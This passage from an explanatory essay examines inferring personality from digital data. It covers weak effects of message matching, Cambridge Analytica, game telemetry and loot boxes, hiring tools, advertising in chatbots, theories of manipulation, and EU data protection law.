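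Both reviews can be right, because an effect of .20 can shrink to almost nothing when the trait has to be inferred. As a rough calculation, suppose that matching a message to someone's real trait has an effect of r = .20, and that the inferred trait correlates .22 with the real one (about 5% of variance). If the errors in the inference are random, the expected effect of matching to the inferred trait is .20 × .22, or .044. In the simple case above, that means 52% persuaded against 48%. Starting from .10, which is more typical of other kinds of matching, gives .022, or 51% against 49%. These figures still include effects on attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

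An effect described as "negligible" may still matter when the behaviour is rare. In the beauty campaign, matching went with 54% more purchases, but so few people bought anything that the correlation between seeing a matched advertisement and buying was only .002. Another common conversion of the same result, which starts from the odds of buying, gives .12. The 54% still has the problems already described, but a near-zero average can't rule out small gains that could be profitable for a company advertising to millions. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) pooled 53 experiments on personalised advertising of all kinds. It found a slight advantage and no sign of publication bias, according to *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, by the trade journalist Randhawa.

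A decisive test would infer people's traits from their data, randomly assign them either a matched message or the single message that works best overall, and compare purchases. Researchers could assign the messages by email or WhatsApp. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 11% gain that the beauty campaign suggests, they would need about 10 million people in each group, because so few people buy. For an app that one person in 200 installs, about 270,000 per group would be enough to detect the same gain. A platform or a large retailer could run such a test in a week, but few university researchers could.

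## Who uses inferred traits, and for what?

Companies buy and sell inferred traits even though the evidence for them is weak. Outsiders can't tell how common this is, because most of what they know comes from sales material, which tends to exaggerate, or from patents and leaked documents, which show what a company considered but not necessarily what it did. Cambridge Analytica is the best-documented case because a regulator seized its computers.

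### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand name of SCL, a British group of companies that worked for political campaigns. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), searched 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and reported its conclusions in a letter to Parliament.

The personality data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. His Facebook app, thisisyourdigitallife, gave people a personality quiz and recorded their Likes. About 300,000 people used it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends unless the friends had blocked this in their privacy settings, so the app gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz scores and Likes to model the personality traits of the users and their friends, who had never taken the quiz.

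Facebook cut back apps' access to friends' data in April 2014 and rejected Kogan's request for an extension. But it let his app keep running during a grace period, and in June his company signed a contract to sell SCL the data or scores modelled from it.

SCL eventually received data on about 30 million registered American voters. It matched these people by name, date of birth and location with the voter and consumer records it already held. A person's entry could then include their address, their age, how often they voted, which party they probably favoured and a predicted personality profile. Further models scored people for partisanship and grouped similar people as possible targets for political advertisements. Some of the Likes in these models were openly political, such as "Re-elect President Obama in 2012", which a campaign can interpret without any theory of personality.

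The firm's marketing claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual" on 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this might be an exaggeration. Its partial list of what SCL held in September 2015 includes these datasets:

| Data | People covered | Data points per person |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | 160 million | About 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | About 500 |
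| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook Likes | 30 million | 570 |
| Personality and similar inventories | 30 million | 10 |

Someone who appeared in all five datasets would have about 4,100 data points, only ten of them from the inventories. Anyone missing from the DataTrust file would have at most about 1,100. The list is incomplete, so the firm's claim could still be true, but most of what SCL held was ordinary marketing data.

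The ICO found that SCL's analysts used ordinary methods. They downloaded free, widely used software, tried several kinds of model and kept whichever predicted best. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of SCL's staff also privately doubted the predictions, and worried about the gap between the company's public statements and its work. There is no sign that SCL's models did better than academic models built on Likes, which were only modestly accurate for new people.

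The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data was used in the 2016 American presidential campaign, but it could not establish which data, if any, a particular campaign had used. It investigated how the firm handled data, not whether the advertisements changed votes. The experiments on matched messages make a large effect on votes unlikely.

The ICO also concluded that nobody could have used Kogan's data in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, because the data SCL received was about American voters. Cambridge Analytica did a little work for the Leave.EU campaign, analysing membership data from the political party UKIP. Byline Times (2020), a British news outlet, complained that supporters of leaving the EU presented the ICO's letter as clearing everyone of wrongdoing, although its scope was limited and informed critics had never made the allegation the ICO dismissed.

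In April 2017 Alexander Nix, the director of SCL Elections, gave Facebook a signed certificate that the company had deleted all the data. The ICO found that staff had searched for the data and run deletion scripts, but were unsure how well this had worked. Kogan and his company had also shared data with other organisations, including the University of Toronto, and investigators found some of it in Gmail accounts.

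### Facebook and insecure teenagers

On 1 May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document by two of Facebook's Australian executives. The document described how monitoring posts, comments and interactions could help the company work out when users felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure", according to The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017). The newspaper was concerned that advertisers could exploit teenagers at such moments.

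In its reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the article's premise misleading. It said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state and that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also said that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that it had never used the data to guide advertisements. It admitted that the research had not gone through the company's usual review.

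Both accounts can be true. Facebook studied its users' moods and shared the research with an advertiser, but neither account shows that anyone bought advertisements aimed at unhappy teenagers. In addition, the document was about moods, not lasting traits.

Facebook's denial does not rule out its delivery software targeting insecure teenagers without anyone selecting a mood, though. If these teenagers were more likely to click on an advertisement for a slimming product, the software could show it to more of them. The leak did not document this happening.

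### What game companies collect

In *Surveilling the gamers* (2023), Kröger, Raschke and colleagues classified the data that video games commonly collect. They used patents and experiments to argue that this data could reveal players' age, gender, emotions, skills, interests, spending habits and personality. According to TechRaptor's news report on an early version, *New White Paper Calls For Greater Gaming Data Collection Scrutiny* (2021), the paper compares the amount of data games collect with the amount social media and dating apps collect.

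Data collection in games is well documented and goes beyond telemetry. In a law review article, Verma, Dal Pont and Nielsen cite a separate Roblox privacy notice for facial animation and Microsoft's privacy statement, which covers voice clips that may include background sounds. Players may not realise how much they have agreed to. A study described in Aalto University's *Online games use dark designs to collect player data* found that the privacy policies and practices of online games contain designs that could mislead or pressure players.

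There is much less evidence that companies use this data to infer personality. A patent doesn't show that anyone uses the idea it describes, and the experiments on personality in entertainment games found either patterns due to chance or tiny correlations.

Some firms sell psychological profiles of players. Quantic Foundry, co-founded by Nick Yee of the World of Warcraft study, sells studios research on what motivates different kinds of players. Solsten, formerly 12traits, sells psychological profiles of a game's audience to guide its design and marketing. Both rely heavily on questionnaires that players choose to fill in, so they mostly describe groups rather than covertly scoring individuals. Reports of their success come from the firms and their clients, who have little reason to publicise failures.

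### Predicting who will quit or pay

Game companies usually want to predict which players are about to quit and which might buy something. They can do this without estimating anyone's personality, because their logs already record which past players quit and which paid.

A common approach is to turn a weighted sum into a probability:

chance of quitting = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −3 + 0.4 × (days since last login) + 0.5 × (losses in a row)

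The weights here are invented, but a computer would fit them to data on past players. If Nina last played yesterday and won, s is −2.6 and her chance of quitting is 7%. If Omar has been away for three days after four straight losses, s is 0.2 and his chance is 55%. The game might then give Omar an easier level, a weaker opponent or a discount. If the training data records who bought something instead of who quit, the same method can choose whom to show an offer.

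In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), Xue, Wu and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts estimated how likely players of a mobile puzzle game were to give up at each level and after each failed attempt. The game then set the difficulty to keep people playing for as many rounds as possible. In a live test, engagement rose by up to 9%, with no clear change in spending. The company has said it does not use such adjustment in the Ultimate Team modes of its sports games, where players suspected it.

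Publishers can also use matchmaking, the choice of opponents and teammates, to sell items. In 2017, Activision received a US patent on matching players to encourage purchases. In one version, the system matches a novice with an expert who uses a weapon the novice might want to buy. After a purchase, it can choose a match in which the new weapon works especially well. Activision said this was exploratory research and it had not put the system into any game.

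A personality score would add little to these systems. Suppose neuroticism correlates .20 with spending, and a score inferred from telemetry correlates .15 with neuroticism, about what combining all the Battlefield 3 variables might achieve. If the errors are random, the inferred score would correlate only .20 × .15 = .03 with spending. The player's past purchases would almost certainly predict spending better. The inferred score also comes from the same log that the direct model already uses, so it adds no information about the player.

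Trait scores are more useful when an organization has no record of the outcome it wants to predict. A studio launching a new game has no past buyers to learn from, and a political campaign rarely finds out whom it persuaded. Trait scores are also easier to reuse. A player's chance of quitting a puzzle game is of no use to an employer, but a conscientiousness score from the same game might seem useful. Kogan's scores, for example, went from a quiz app to a voter database.

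The weakness of personality inference does little to protect players from manipulation within a game, though. Many games sell loot boxes, which are paid packs of random rewards. *Secondary analysis of loot box spending relative to problem gambling severity and personal income* (Close et al., 2021) found that the industry earned a disproportionate share of its loot box revenue from people with gambling problems, not from people with high incomes. A model that predicts loot box spending will therefore tend to pick out people with gambling problems, even if nobody designed it to and the database has no column for gambling or personality. A studio could use such a model without breaking a promise never to score its players' personalities.

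A company could also use the same model to help the players it flags, for example by suggesting a break or a spending limit.

### Scoring job applicants

Employers have used personality questionnaires for decades, and several firms now offer to replace them with games, video interviews or automatic analysis of a CV.

Pymetrics, which the recruitment software company Harver bought in 2022, asked applicants to play about a dozen short games. In one, which is meant to measure appetite for risk, they earned money by pumping up a balloon and lost the money if it burst. The software then compared each applicant's results with those of the employer's successful staff. The company described the results as traits, but this comparison gave employers something closer to a direct prediction.

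Pymetrics paid for an outside audit and published it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the company checked its models for unequal pass rates between men and women and between ethnic groups, as it said. The audit did not test whether the games predict job performance.

HireVue, another vendor, sells video interviews in which software scores applicants' recorded answers. The software used to analyse their faces as well as their words. A privacy campaign group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped the facial analysis, saying it no longer added much to the analysis of applicants' words. That explanation fits the results of the virtual reality study PersonalityScanner, in which facial data improved predictions only slightly once the software had the players' speech.

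Outside tests of trait scores from video have had poor results. In 2021, reporters at Bavaria's public broadcaster tested software from the Munich company Retorio that produced Big Five scores from short videos. An actress's scores changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf, and when a bookshelf was added to the background. Retorio had trained its software on people's impressions of the speakers. If those people thought someone in front of a bookshelf looked conscientious, a model that copied their impressions would score that person higher on conscientiousness.

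CV analysis has similar problems. Rhea and colleagues (2022), in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring*, audited two commercial tools, Crystal and Humantic AI. Crystal often inferred a different personality from the same CV when it was submitted as plain text instead of a PDF, so the scores that changed can't be measuring anything stable about the applicant. Humantic AI linked data about people across separate submissions, often incorrectly.

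These tools have changed since the tests, and language models may have made them more consistent. Employers can easily check consistency by submitting the same CV twice. Checking whether the scores predict job performance is harder, because employers see only how the people they hired perform.

### Chatbots, memory and advertising

Chatbots are the newest place where companies could use inferred traits, and the richest, because people tell them about their plans, quarrels and worries. Some services now use these conversations to choose advertisements, and a language model could infer personality from them. OpenAI and Meta have published descriptions of how conversations influence advertising, but none mentions a personality score.

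OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by late October they had reached 89 countries, according to Zoltan (2026) in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*. The advertisements appear below answers on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the system considers the context and intent of the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and advertisements the user has hidden or clicked on. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages.

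What a person wants is different from their personality traits. Someone asking about a weekend in Vienna probably wants a hotel, whatever their personality. Memory blurs this distinction. If ChatGPT has stored that a user hates crowds and worries about money, a system that picks a quiet, refundable hotel has in effect targeted an anxious introvert, without scoring them for neuroticism or extraversion. OpenAI has not said that its system works this way, and outsiders can't easily test whether it does.

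OpenAI openly infers one personal characteristic, age, from people's digital footprints. To avoid showing advertisements to people under 18, it uses signals such as when and how someone uses ChatGPT and the topics they discuss.

Accounts differ on whether users must opt in to personalised advertisements. Zoltan says personalisation is on by default wherever OpenAI offers it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, says OpenAI asks people to opt in first. Pogorelec wrote a week after the European launch, so the rules may have differed by place or changed since. OpenAI says personalised advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

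OpenAI also says that advertisers never receive users' chats, memories, names or email addresses. However, Cox (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers can target people whose email address, phone number or phone identifier they already have. OpenAI's reply, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), is that a list must match at least 25,000 users before it can be used for targeting, and that advertisers can't see who matched. This limits the targeting of individuals but not of personality types. A retailer that had inferred its customers' traits could upload the 50,000 it considered most impulsive without telling OpenAI what they had in common.

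Researchers at the Spanish institute IMDEA found that six of nine AI chatbots passed chat titles or links to outside tracking services (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. A title such as "Coping with panic at work" would reveal a good deal to a tracking company, even without the rest of the chat.

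Meta uses people's chats with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose what they see on Facebook and Instagram, but shows no advertisements inside the chatbot. Meta (2025) announced that this would start on 16 December 2025, when more than a billion people a month were using Meta AI. Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups or advertisements for boots. The company says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements.

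Meta's list of excluded topics does not include personality, and filtering by topic would not prevent a model from inferring it, because signs of neuroticism, for example, can appear in messages about work, travel or home repairs. However, Meta's announcement describes interests and does not indicate that the company estimates traits.

EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose until October 2025 that it would use the chats for advertising. According to *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026), Meta also planned to use people's activity with other businesses to personalise the chatbot's replies from July 2026. A reply can carry a matched message without looking like an advertisement. OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but Zoltan points out that nobody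 outside the company can verify that.

The other services vary widely. The table gives the position that Zoltan found on 6 December 2026.

| Service | Where advertisements appear | What can influence them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers on the Free and Go plans | Current chat; also past chats and memory if personalisation is on |
| Microsoft Copilot | In chats, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | Current chat; also chat history, memories and other Microsoft data if personalisation is on |
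| Meta AI | On Facebook and Instagram | Chats, except on excluded topics; not in the EU, UK or South Korea |
| Google's AI search answers | In and around the answers | The search; also the user's Google advertising profile if personalisation is on |
| Gemini app | None yet, but Google is hiring for it | Chats not used by default |
| Amazon's Alexa+ | In conversations | Amazon activity |
| Grok | Announced in 2025, no launch found | Not known |
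| Claude and Perplexity | None | Not applicable |

Zoltan found no setting that stops Meta AI chats from influencing ads, although users can keep their WhatsApp chats separate by leaving that account out of Meta's Accounts Center.

Companion apps, in which people talk to an artificial friend or partner, probably hold the most revealing conversations. The Mozilla Foundation reviewed 11 romantic chatbots in February 2024 and concluded that all but one might share or sell users' personal data. That finding is nearly three years old and is based on privacy policies, which describe what a company allows itself to do. It is unknown whether any of these companies has sold a personality profile.

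## What are the ethical objections, and how strong are they?

A correct inference about someone's traits can expose something they wanted to keep private, a wrong one can lose them a job, and a message based on either can be manipulative. An argument against one of these objections can strengthen another. For example, the defence that the predictions are too weak to matter counters the privacy objection, but weak predictions are also wrong more often.

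### Does sharing data mean agreeing to the inference?

People who like a band's page on Facebook know that they are revealing their taste in music, but they probably don't know that their Likes also give clues to how anxious they are. Critics argue that people who agree to reveal their musical taste have not thereby agreed to reveal their anxiety.

People draw conclusions about each other all the time without asking permission. A colleague may decide that you are shy because you never come to the pub. Nobody can control every opinion about them, which somewhat weakens the objection to inferring personality without consent. But you can talk to the colleague and correct the impression, and the colleague is unlikely to sell it to an insurer.

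The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why that difference matters. It holds that information should be shared according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it. These norms depend on the kind of information, the social setting, who receives it and on what terms (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*). Patients expect their doctor to send a test result to a specialist, but not to their employer. Similarly, players might expect a studio to use telemetry to fix a level that is too hard. Turning the same log into a conscientiousness score for a recruiter would break those norms, even though the log was never a secret.

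Asking for consent at sign-up doesn't fully solve the problem. Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that users struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from their text, which makes it hard for them to consent to those inferences. Norms can also change to suit companies, because players would come to expect personality scoring if every studio did it.

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, reject users' expectations as a test of fairness because a practice can be common without being justified. They would make companies justify risky inferences before using them on a large scale. A company would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and that the data and methods are reliable. People could also challenge an inference afterwards.

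The right would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and inferences that are hard to verify but influence important decisions. An employer who wanted to judge applicants by how they play a puzzle game at home would have to explain why leisure is a fair basis for hiring. The employer would also fail the reliability test on current evidence, because games made for entertainment reveal little about personality. An advertiser who guessed that someone was outgoing would probably not need to justify the guess.

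### What people say when they see the inferences

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that extracts facts from someone's ChatGPT history and draws further conclusions about such things as their goals, relationships and psychological traits. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States spent about 15 minutes browsing the tool's conclusions about them. Each then rated twelve, six they had chosen themselves and six the tool had chosen as especially sensitive, except for one person who had only eleven to rate. This gave 215 ratings.

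Comfort averaged 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and people reported far more interest than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged only 1.7 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman didn't dispute the inference that she might be socially isolated, but she had not expected the system to work it out from her chats.

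People rated 166 of the inferences (77%) as accurate, but in 23 of those cases they didn't think the information was useful for the system to have. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Another 22 inferences were inaccurate and made people uncomfortable. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job description the user had pasted in as a fact about the user.

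Comfort also depended heavily on who would use the inference, as these average ratings show.

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves its conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

This pattern fits Nissenbaum's theory, since the same fact was acceptable in one place and unwelcome in another. Participants said they had chosen to deal with the platform but had no such agreement with the other recipients. However, each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people objected to advertisers having the information or to its use for advertising.

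The study's eighteen participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, so they can't represent users in general. People willing to upload their chat history to a research tool are probably also less worried about privacy than most. On the other hand, half of the inferences were ones the tool classified as sensitive, which probably lowered the comfort ratings. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT's own systems may produce different ones. Reactions to inferences about psychological traits varied too much to show a pattern.

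### Is a matched message manipulative?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) compares many definitions, and three of its ideas are especially relevant to matched messages.

The first objection is to hidden influence. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. If your friends parade martinis in front of you, they are tempting you openly, and you can take that into account. If they secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol, they have manipulated you, even if you make a better decision. Susser and colleagues consider manipulation more worrying when it closely targets someone's weaknesses, but they treat only the hiddenness as essential.

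Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness, which they can do openly.

A third approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning. A strict reading covers little beyond subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, while a loose one includes dressing up for a job interview, which impresses people without giving them much of a reason. A more useful version defines manipulation as influence that makes someone's reasoning worse.

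The table applies these accounts to three cases.

| Case | Hidden influence? | Exploited weakness? | Worse reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face cream advertisement reworded for extraverts | Yes, if readers don't know why they see it | No | Hardly |
| A discount timed for an impulsive player | Yes, if the timing is secret | Yes | Probably |
| A health message suited to an anxious reader | Yes, if the tailoring is secret | Only if it feeds the anxiety | Only if it exaggerates the danger |

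Readers know that a face cream advertisement is trying to sell face cream, but they may not know that they are seeing this version because software has classified them as outgoing. Susser and colleagues call Cambridge Analytica's practices manipulative partly because voters were unlikely to know about the tailoring. But they also argue that graphic warnings on cigarette packets are not manipulative, because the average person can roughly work out why the warnings are there. People who know that online advertising is personalised might similarly work out why they see a particular advertisement.

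Telling people about the tailoring made no detectable difference to its effect in Matz and colleagues' experiments, so the effect doesn't seem to depend much on secrecy. Appealing to someone's enjoyment of parties also doesn't exploit a weakness, so this case seems no worse than ordinary advertising.

The discount is harder to judge, because a lower price is a real reason to buy and only the timing is hidden. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber's app urged drivers to earn a little more when they were logging off. They don't consider this manipulative, because drivers can see what the app is doing, but they would worry if it secretly timed the messages for when drivers' bills were due.

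If the game openly announces, "You often buy after losing, so here is 50% off," the influence is no longer hidden, so on Susser and colleagues' account it isn't manipulation. That conclusion seems mistaken for a player who has trouble stopping. They reply that people who give in to an open temptation they could resist have acted on bad reasons, and that people who can't resist it have been coerced. The offer could still be wrong, but for a reason other than manipulation.

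Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that this account leaves out too much, because guilt trips are manipulative even when everyone can see what is going on. He proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Roughly, a manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether the method shows them good reasons to do it. This description fits software that optimises only for sales, because it keeps whatever timing sells most, whether or not the player has any reason to buy.

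A vaccine reminder for anxious readers could calmly explain the side effects or dwell on the worst things the disease can do. Fear is not always a sign of manipulation, because some dangers are frightening. The philosopher Robert Noggle asks whether the emotion suits the situation. By that test, the calm reminder is fine, but one that exaggerates the danger is manipulative.

Good results don't settle whether manipulation is justified. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who manipulates a friend to stop them going back to an abusive partner. That may be justified, but helping honestly would be better where possible, as it nearly always is for a health service.

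Advertisers might reply that every message needs some wording, so choosing the wording that suits the reader can't be wrong. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door. He isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable.

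The objection about exploiting weakness separates the three cases best. By that standard, the timed discount is the real problem, the advertisement for extraverts is acceptable, and the health message depends on how it affects the reader's anxiety. The objection about hidden influence applies to all three if the tailoring is secret and to none if it isn't. Secrecy still matters, because people can't resist an influence they don't know about. It matters more in politics, where Susser and colleagues think that interfering with people's choices threatens democracy as well as the individual.

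### When the score is wrong

A wrong trait score does little harm if it only leads to a badly chosen advertisement, but it can do much more if it is used to decide what someone is allowed to do. Suppose a gaming platform tried to reduce abuse by restricting chat for the 5% of players with the lowest inferred agreeableness. Suppose also that the scores correlated .28 with self-reports, the average for agreeableness in the Facebook studies, and that both followed bell curves. Only about 13% of the restricted players would be among the least agreeable 5% by self-report, and about 27% would be more agreeable than average. The platform would do better to moderate what players write.

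In hiring, a wrong score is also harder to challenge than a mistake about an applicant's degree, because rejected applicants can't prove that they would have been conscientious in the job. Wachter and Mittelstadt worry most about this kind of inference because it is hard to verify and has serious consequences.

Employers can fairly reply that human interviewers misjudge people too, and a score is easier to audit than an interviewer's impression. But different interviewers make different mistakes, so an applicant who makes a poor impression on one may do well with the next. If many employers buy the same software, an applicant it scores wrongly may be rejected by all of them.

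### Weak predictions and large audiences

Some of the objections are less serious because the predictions are weak. A score that is barely better than a guess reveals little about anyone, and messages based on it will mostly be poorly matched to their recipients. But in hiring and moderation, weak accuracy makes the objections more serious, because more people get a score they don't deserve.

Failing to manipulate people doesn't excuse a company for trying. Susser and colleagues compare this to the difference between lying and deceiving, since someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has still lied. They recommend looking at whether the sender tried to conceal the influence, exploit a vulnerability and target individuals, because it is often impossible to establish whether the attempt worked. By this standard, one can condemn Cambridge Analytica without believing that it changed an election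 result. Even so, a failed attempt does less harm than a successful one.

The opposite argument is that tiny effects add up when a message reaches millions of people, but this makes them important only if each case does real harm. At the rate seen in the 2017 beauty campaign, matched advertisements shown to 10 million women would sell about 530 more products than mismatched ones. That hardly matters if the product is face cream, but it could do a lot of damage if the product is a loot box and many of the extra buyers have gambling problems.

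The same arithmetic applies to any mass message, including the best single advertisement sent to everyone. Scale is therefore an objection to personality matching in particular only if matched advertisements work better than that single advertisement, and there is little evidence that they do.

The argument from scale is stronger for privacy than for manipulation, because privacy harms don't depend on changing anyone's behaviour. Aleksandr Kogan's quiz app collected data on up to 290 people for each person who used it, and nearly all of them had not consented.

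### The case for inferring traits

Advocates of personalisation argue that software serves people better when it understands them. Monteiro and colleagues describe a widely shared goal in AI research of building "proactive" assistants that infer what users need, so that users don't have to explain it. Participants in their study were more comfortable with an inference the more useful they thought it was (a correlation of .61), and one said she could put aside being "a little creeped out" if the system saved her time.

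Game designers can argue that a game that adapts to its players frustrates and bores fewer of them. In health care, the diary studies suggest that a model could detect a patient getting worse between appointments. People may also learn about themselves. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study said the tool revealed patterns they had missed when reading the chat logs.

These benefits are real, but few depend on inferring personality and none require secrecy. Anyone curious about their own personality can fill in the BFI-2, which is far more accurate than an estimate from their posts. A game can let players choose the difficulty. Inference is more useful for things people can't easily report, such as gradual changes over several months, and patients can agree to being monitored in this way in advance.

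Secrecy may not even improve accuracy. In the small Tartu experiment, a chatbot that assessed people openly did about as well as the covert one, so companies have little reason to think they must hide the assessment.

### Children and people who struggle to stop

The objections are strongest when the person is a child or is prone to compulsive play or spending. A parent may have accepted the terms on a child's behalf, and a young child may not understand that a friendly character in a game is selling something. Susser and colleagues' test for hidden influence relies on what an average person can work out, so a sales pitch that counts as open under the test can still be hidden from a child.

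Susser and colleagues consider it manipulative "beyond any doubt" to target teenagers with advertisements when they feel insecure. For them, the only question is whether Facebook did this, as the leaked document seemed to suggest and the company denies. Wachter and Mittelstadt note that European data protection regulators have used a similar example, in which companies profile children playing online games as susceptible to advertisements.

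Although personality predictions are weak, studios can still identify compulsive players from their purchase records. Consent is a poor defence, because players who accept a game's terms haven't agreed to let the studio exploit their loss of control. Guilt about spending may be one of the few things that restrains these players.

In *Choice Hygiene for “Consumer Neuroscientists”?*, Christensen, Farahi and colleagues (2022) ask whether it is ethical for marketers to break down defences such as guilt. They retell the story of Ernest Dichter, a psychoanalyst who found in the 1950s that housewives felt guilty about using instant cake mix. He advised the manufacturer to make them add a fresh egg, which the mix didn't need, and sales rose. A banner that shows a compulsive player how much a discount "saves" may remove guilt in the same way.

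But a ban on inference would also remove some protections. OpenAI estimates users' ages partly to avoid showing advertisements to children, and a game can't suggest a break to a player who is losing control unless it can detect the problem. Weak predictions are also much more acceptable for protecting players than for selling to them, because an unnecessary suggestion to take a break wastes a few seconds, whereas a well-timed discount may lead a compulsive player to spend their rent money.

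The same company usually decides whether to offer a player a break or a discount, which creates a conflict of interest. People with gambling problems provide a disproportionate share of loot box revenue, so a studio that helps them stop loses some of its income.

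## What does the law allow?

Few laws mention personality, and almost none forbid companies from inferring it. What a company may do with an inferred trait depends mostly on whether it counts as personal data and whether it counts as sensitive data, which gets stronger protection.

### Is an inferred trait personal data?

In the European Union, an inferred personality score is almost certainly personal data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, in a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, that this includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. A conscientiousness score is an assessment, whether or not it is accurate.

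A personality score can be personal data even without a name attached. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, and its Belgian counterpart treat a player number as personal data if it lets a game single out one player and treat them differently (AEPD, *Recommendations and best practices for data protection in video games*, 2026).

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and related laws. Under the proposal, data would not be personal for a company that had no realistic way of identifying the person, even if another company could. A firm that bought trait scores attached to scrambled player numbers might then fall outside the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that national governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the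 existing definition. The European Parliament still has to settle its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish business organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks had paused over a split in the largest party group.

### Is it sensitive data?

Under the GDPR, companies may not process special categories of data without a special justification, usually the person's explicit consent. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Personality is not on the list, so an extraversion score gets only the ordinary protection.

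Neuroticism is a harder case, because data that reveals someone's mental health is sensitive, and the Court of Justice interprets "reveals" broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the customer may have bought them for somebody else. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it ruled that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company therefore can't defend its guesses about people's mental health by arguing that they are inaccurate.

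However, a typical inferred score is a very weak indicator of anyone's health. If questionnaire scores for neuroticism correlate .50 with symptoms of anxiety, and inferred scores correlate .33 with questionnaire scores (the average for Facebook data), then inferred scores correlate about .17 with the symptoms, assuming the errors are random. The 10% of users with the highest inferred scores would average only about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in symptoms. If such a weak link were enough to make data sensitive, almost any data about a person would be sensitive, including their taste in music.

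No court seems to have decided when a trait score counts as health data. The answer probably depends heavily on how the score is used. A company that uses neuroticism scores to find customers for a sleep remedy is guessing at people's health and would struggle to argue otherwise.

According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, an early draft of the Digital Omnibus limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a special category. This would have settled the matter in companies' favour by excluding anything they worked out by profiling. The Commission dropped this change from its final proposal, as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

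### What the GDPR requires of a company that profiles people

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, interests, behaviour or performance at work. Estimating someone's Big Five scores from posts or telemetry clearly fits this definition. Profiling is legal if the company has one of six legal bases for it, three of which are relevant here.

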